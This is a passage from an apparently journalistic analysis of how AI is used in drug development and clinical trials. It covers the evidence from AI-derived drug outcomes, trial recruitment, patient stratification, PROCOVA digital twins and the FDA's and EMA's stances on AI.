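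DSP-1181 is harder to classify because safety was not the problem and a Phase I trial could not have shown whether the drug relieved obsessive-compulsive disorder. The remaining explanations include how it behaved in the body and doubts about whether it was worth a larger investment. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cites the case as evidence that faster discovery does not guarantee clinical success. That conclusion is correct, but the case does not show that the molecule was ineffective.

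The same caution applies to VRG50635, an ALS drug. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks because it did not get beyond an early-stage trial. Many ALS drugs found in other ways have also failed, so this failure is disappointing but not surprising.

These five drugs are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Still, they cast some doubt on the idea that AI has solved safety and that only efficacy remains a problem. They also suggest that AI's record is weaker for choosing targets than for designing molecules. Zasocitinib succeeded in Phase III with a target that others had found. Of the three drugs here whose targets AI chose, BEN-2293 failed, VRG50635 stalled and rentosertib has one small encouraging trial. Three drugs are far too few to show that AI chooses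 targets badly, but they don't yet suggest that it chooses them better than people do.

### What one approval would prove

The FDA's decision on zasocitinib in March 2027 will probably get more attention than it deserves as evidence about AI. According to BIO, about 91% of drugs that reached regulatory review in 2011–2020 won approval. Phase III results have already shown that zasocitinib clears psoriasis better than two existing pills. Approval would mainly add the FDA's judgement that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

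Approval would show that heavy use of computation, including some machine learning, can help design a drug that is good enough to sell. It would not show that these methods raise the success rate, because drugs developed in the ordinary way also get approved.

Suppose that 20 AI-derived drugs had been in development long enough to succeed or fail, and that each had the ordinary 7.9% chance of approval. The chance of at least one approval would be:

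1 − (1 − 0.079)²⁰ ≈ 81%

If AI had doubled each drug's chance of approval to 15.8%, the chance of at least one approval would be 97%. Someone who first thought it equally likely that AI had doubled the rate or left it unchanged, and then learned only that at least one drug had been approved, should raise the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 55%.

The headline "first AI drug approved" also leaves out the number that matters most, which is how many of the other AI drugs failed. If one of 20 drugs won approval and the other 19 failed, that result would be almost three times as likely at the ordinary success rate as at double that rate. The first approval would then be mild evidence against a doubling, however good the drug was. Five approvals out of 20 would be about eight times as likely at the doubled rate. The number 20 is only an illustration, and real drugs do not all have the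 same chance of approval.

A rejection would be just as hard to interpret. The FDA can reject an application because of a problem at a factory or because it needs more safety data. Neither reason would change zasocitinib's result in the head-to-head trial, where 36.5% of the people who took it had clear skin after 16 weeks.

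## Whether AI can improve the trials themselves

Rentosertib's Phase III trial is due to take about three years, although each patient takes the drug or a placebo for only one year. Finding patients and processing their data take up much of the remaining time. AI that finds patients faster could shorten the trial, but it would not make the drug more likely to work.

Other uses of AI could change a trial's result by helping a company enrol the patients most likely to respond, pick the right dose or measure the drug's effect more precisely. These improvements give an effective drug a better chance of succeeding in the trial, so they are relevant to Huynh's remark about trial outcomes. Faster recruitment is relevant only when a trial would otherwise have closed for lack of patients.

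### Finding hospitals, finding patients and cleaning data

A Phase III trial may run at hundreds of hospitals and clinics, known as sites. The company has to choose them before it knows how many patients each will recruit, and some recruit none. Site-selection models predict recruitment from a site's performance in earlier trials, the number of suitable patients in its health records and the number of competing trials nearby.

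Suppose a trial needs 300 patients and opens 60 sites. Twelve recruit nobody, and the other 48 each recruit five patients every eight months, so recruitment takes ten months. Using a model to replace the 12 empty sites with ones that recruit at the same rate as the rest would have cut this to eight months. Saving two months is useful for one trial, but it is less than 2% of a ten-year development programme.

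Patient matching happens inside each site, where staff check people's records against a list of conditions for joining. Many of these conditions appear only in doctors' free-text notes, which a language model can read to flag the people who seem to qualify. *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (Unlu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised test of this at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients who might qualify for a heart failure trial to screening by staff alone or by staff with a language model. Thirty-five patients enrolled from the AI-assisted group and 19 from the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 25.

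The model probably helped because staff had more records than time. A site that had already approached every eligible patient would gain much less.

Data cleaning means finding missing or contradictory entries and asking the sites to correct them, which must happen before the company can lock the database and analyse the results. Novo Nordisk runs AI agents inside live trials to spot incomplete data and gaps in the trial plan, and to warn managers before these cause delays, according to PYMNTS. The aim is to save weeks or months, but PYMNTS gives no measured saving. Catching errors early can also protect a result, because a site cannot go back and take a measurement it missed a year ago.

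Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, doubts that AI will reach the expensive parts of a trial. He told Primack and Rychlewski that AI's uses would be "surface level", such as statistics, locking the database and writing documents for the FDA. In his view, the hard work is opening hundreds of sites, negotiating with them, enrolling patients and monitoring the data.

The heart failure comparison is the best evidence against this, because it measured enrolment itself and had a proper control group. But it covered only one trial at one hospital group and involved no negotiations with new sites. Novo's agents do some of the monitoring that Salehizadeh thought AI would miss, but they are weaker evidence without a measured result. Salehizadeh may well be right about contracts and site start-up, but seems too pessimistic about finding patients.

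Brian O'Dwyer, who runs clinical development at IQVIA, partly shares the doubt. In *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), O'Dwyer lists study start-up, patient identification and data handling as current uses of AI, but gives no figures for what they save. O'Dwyer also writes that overloaded site staff create risks that technology alone cannot solve, and recommends adding support workers at sites. IQVIA has a commercial interest in both the use of AI and the extra site support.

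### Trials still got longer in 2025

The industry as a whole slowed down, whatever these tools save on individual trials. O'Dwyer reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, matching the 2022 peak. Enrolment lengthened from 14.9 months to 16.3. Gaps between trials took up about 17 months of a typical programme in 2024, according to Business Wire, and grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute.

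These figures account for roughly half of the slowdown. If a programme runs three trials in a row and each takes 1.4 months longer to fill, that adds about four months. The wider gaps add three more, for a total of seven out of about 13. (The sum is rough, because medians do not add up exactly.)

The enrolment figure is also misleading on its own. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials enrolled faster in 2025 but made up a larger share of the trials finishing enrolment. Because cancer trials are slow to fill, their larger share raises the overall figure even as they get faster. Suppose cancer trials take 26 months to fill, other trials take ten, and 30% of trials are for cancer. The average is 14.8 months. If cancer trials speed up to 24 months but their share rises to 45%, the average rises to 16.3 months.

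The longer timelines make it hard to believe that AI has transformed recruitment across the industry, though they do not show that AI tools failed. Trials also became slightly simpler, which makes such a transformation even harder to believe. They had fewer eligibility criteria and slightly fewer participants than the year before (IQVIA, 2026). Roland reads the evidence similarly and finds an effect of AI on success rates at smaller companies, but not on overall speed.

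The gaps between trials may be the hardest part for AI to shorten. During a gap, a company analyses its results, decides whether to continue, writes the next trial plan and often raises money. Software can speed up the analysis and writing, but it cannot do much for a small company waiting for investors. Smaller companies started 68% of all trials in 2025.

### Choosing patients who can respond

Enrolling the right patients can make far more difference than enrolling them quickly. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of participants needed is:

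n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. A trial of a drug with a d of 0.5 needs 63 patients per group, or 126 in all.

Suppose that only 30% of patients can benefit, perhaps because the others have a form of the disease that doesn't involve the drug's target. The average effect then falls to 30% of its size, or 0.15. Because the formula squares the effect, the trial needs 1,394 participants, about 11 times as many (1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11). The drug works just as well for the people it helps, but a company that ran the trial with 126 patients would probably conclude that the drug had failed.

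A test that predicts who can benefit solves the problem only if it is accurate. The table compares a perfect test with one that correctly classifies 80% of the people who can benefit and 80% of those who cannot.

| How the company selects patients | Share enrolled who can benefit | Participants needed | People tested to find them | Chance of success with only 126 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
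| No selection | 30% | 1,394 | None | 13% |
| Test that is right 80% of the time | 63% | 316 | 832 | 43% |
| Perfect test | 100% | 126 | 420 | 80% |

Even the imperfect test reduces the number of participants needed by more than three quarters. But a company that assumed the test was perfect and enrolled only 126 people would have less than a 50% chance of success. If the test were no better than a coin toss, the company would need as many participants as in the first row and would also have paid for the testing.

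That testing can be expensive. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI*, a review, lists screening costs that total about $9,300 for a person who has every scan and test. The review also estimates that of 100 people considered for an Alzheimer's trial, only 15 on average complete it. Stricter selection would lower that number, so a method that lets a trial enroll fewer people can still slow recruitment.

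The most striking published example concerns lanabecestat, an Alzheimer's drug that AstraZeneca developed with Eli Lilly. It blocks an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. The AMARANTH trial enrolled about 2,200 people, according to *Turning failure into success*, and ended early because the drug was not slowing their mental decline, although it reduced amyloid.

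In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data using a machine-learning model. They had trained the model on 256 people from a separate research study to predict who would decline and who would stay stable. It used three measurements: amyloid on brain scans, the density of grey matter in a region important for memory, and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The model was right about 91% of the time in cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest.

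They then used pre-treatment measurements to sort the AMARANTH patients into slow and rapid progressors. Among the slow progressors, those on the higher dose declined 46% less on a standard dementia scale than those on placebo. The rapid progressors showed no significant benefit.

This is a reason to run another trial, not evidence that the drug works. Two doses, two groups of patients and two measures of mental decline gave eight comparisons in which a benefit could appear. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant about a third of the time. Vaghari and colleagues found that the drug's effect differed between the groups over time, but that result was not conclusive. Other drugs that block the same enzyme have also failed.

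The model had learned to predict how fast people would decline, not who would respond to lanabecestat. Statisticians call the first kind of measurement prognostic and the second predictive. Slow progressors might plausibly respond better because their disease is at an earlier stage, but the model's accuracy at forecasting decline is not evidence that they do. The only convincing test would be a new trial that gave the drug or a placebo to people whom the model had picked in advance.

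### Choosing the dose

A good drug can also fail in a trial because the dose is too low, or so high that side effects hide the benefit. A low dose may partly explain why deucravacitinib did worse than zasocitinib.

Drugmakers have long predicted the effects of a dose with models like the one Takeda used to compare those two drugs. These models are built from equations for how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Machine learning could add to them by estimating how the right dose varies with a patient's age, genes or other medicines.

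In June 2026 the FDA listed new draft guidance on using dose models, not specifically AI ones, to choose the first dose that people receive in Phase I. That dose is meant to be low enough to be safe, so better predictions would mainly protect volunteers and save some early steps. Improving the odds of success in Phase II would require accurately predicting the dose that works best in patients. This is harder because it depends on how the disease responds.

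### Digital twins of patients

A patient's digital twin is a computer forecast of how that person's disease would progress without the new drug. The best-studied method keeps a real control group, whose members receive a placebo or an existing treatment, and uses the forecasts to remove some of the noise from the comparison. A more ambitious idea, which attracted attention, was to replace the people in the control group with their forecasts.

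The method, prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA), comes from the San Francisco company Unlearn. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) divides it into three steps.

First, the company trains a model on data from people who received a placebo or standard care in the past. The model uses measurements from a new participant's first visit to predict how that person would fare on placebo. The prediction is a single number called the prognostic score.

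Second, the company estimates how closely the scores will match real outcomes and works out how many participants it needs. It should assume a somewhat weaker match than it found in the old data, because models usually do worse on new patients.

Third, after the trial, statisticians fit an ordinary regression to the results:

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × prognostic score + error

Treatment is 1 for people who took the drug and 0 for everyone else, so b is the estimated effect of the drug. The score accounts for some of the differences between patients that are unrelated to treatment. If one person declines by six points and another by two, the gap looks like noise unless the model can predict it from their first-visit measurements.

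If r is the correlation between the scores and the outcomes, the method removes a share r² of the variance, the statistical measure of that noise. The number of participants the trial needs falls by about the same share. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it by about 9%, and halving it would take a correlation of about 0.7.

A poor model does little harm as long as the trial assigns people to groups at random. The company calculates the scores from information collected before treatment, so bad forecasts are equally bad in both groups and make the method useless without creating a false benefit.

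*Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025), from the drugmaker AbbVie and Unlearn, tested PROCOVA on a finished Phase II trial of tilavonemab in 453 people with early Alzheimer's. After 96 weeks, the correlation between predicted and actual decline was 0.36 on one measure and 0.31 on the other. PROCOVA reduced the variance by about 11%, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it could have cut the number of participants by 5 to 10%, or about 23 to 45 people.

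AbbVie could instead have kept all 453 participants and gained precision. In a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, an 11% reduction in variance raises that chance to about 84%. This is the only way digital twins make success more likely, and it helps only drugs that work.

Unlearn has quoted larger numbers, telling NeurologyLive that its twins could shrink control groups by up to 33% in three Johnson & Johnson trials and up to 26% in a Phase II trial with AbbVie. Much of the difference arises because these percentages cover only the control group. In a trial with two equal groups, a 33% smaller control group means only about 17% fewer participants overall. Unlearn put the overall reduction for the AbbVie trial at up to 15%, still more than the 5 to 10% in the published analysis, if both refer to the same trial.

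It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review, reports savings of roughly 9 to 15% in sponsors' own analyses, and about the same from an independent team using a much simpler method that looks up similar past patients. The 11% reduction in the AbbVie trial is also relative to no adjustment, whereas trials commonly adjust for a few basic measurements, such as age. The advantage over what a competent statistician would do anyway is therefore probably smaller.

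Even a modest gain could matter in rare diseases, where there may be no more patients to enrol. SCA2 is an inherited disease that damages coordination, and *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients* found that this method and related ones narrowed the confidence intervals. But MedCity News was probably right to call digital twins in clinical trials a hyped technology that had not yet succeeded.

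### How regulators treat digital twins

The EMA accepted PROCOVA in 2022 for the main analysis of trials whose outcome is a score or measurement rather than an event such as death. It approved the statistical method but did not endorse any particular model or a general procedure for training one. It warned that old data may no longer be a good guide when standard treatment changes, and it wants companies to show that the method improves on simpler adjustments.

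The FDA reached a similar view. It turned down Unlearn's application to a pilot programme for new methods because its existing guidance already covered the method. *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024) reproduces the agency's comments. The FDA described the approach as valid in principle but said it "may or may not" be more precise than traditional adjustment. It also advised caution about shrinking trials, because the model may predict less well in the new trial than it did in the old data.

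Statisticians at European regulators were even less enthusiastic at a meeting in May 2026, according to the minutes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry. They had seen few submissions with such combined scores and not many that used machine learning. They found the scores hard to interpret, and some doubted that companies should make trials smaller, because a trial also has to reveal side effects and show how the drug works in different groups of patients. Industry representatives replied that a score used only to improve precision does not need to be interpretable. That seems right for a randomised trial, but it does not address the concern about side effects. A company can avoid that objection by keeping the trial at full size and using the score to make the results more precise.

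Using twins without a control group is much riskier. Unlearn is supplying forecasts for a study of an experimental ALS treatment in which every patient receives the drug. If the forecasts are too pessimistic, the drug could look effective even if it is not, and there is no placebo group to check them against. The companies sensibly plan to use the twins only for exploratory analysis.

### The FDA's position in late 2026

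The FDA has published draft guidance on AI in drug applications but has not finalized it. The draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery or tools that only make a company more efficient. It would therefore cover a model that helps to estimate a drug's effect, but would not normally cover one that picks trial sites.

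Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes the draft's seven-step process for deciding whether to trust a model for a particular use. A company using the model defines the question and the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It plans tests to suit that risk, carries them out, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. By that standard, a twin that replaces a control group needs far more evidence than one that makes a comparison between two real groups more precise.

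FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. These submissions range from laboratory work to manufacturing, so the total does not show how often AI affected a trial's design or result. In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development.

The FDA has since proposed a pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials, but companies and academics asked it to clarify the aims and set specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had pushed hardest for AI inside the agency, left in 2026, as did its chief AI officer. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, still called AI a top priority.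 Diamantas was then due to leave too, and Sara Brenner was to take over, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

In November 2026 the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. The agency now refers to AI as "super intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to change the term. Until the guidance is final, a company that wants to rely on AI in a trial has to settle the details with the FDA staff reviewing its drug, as the agency also told Unlearn to expect.
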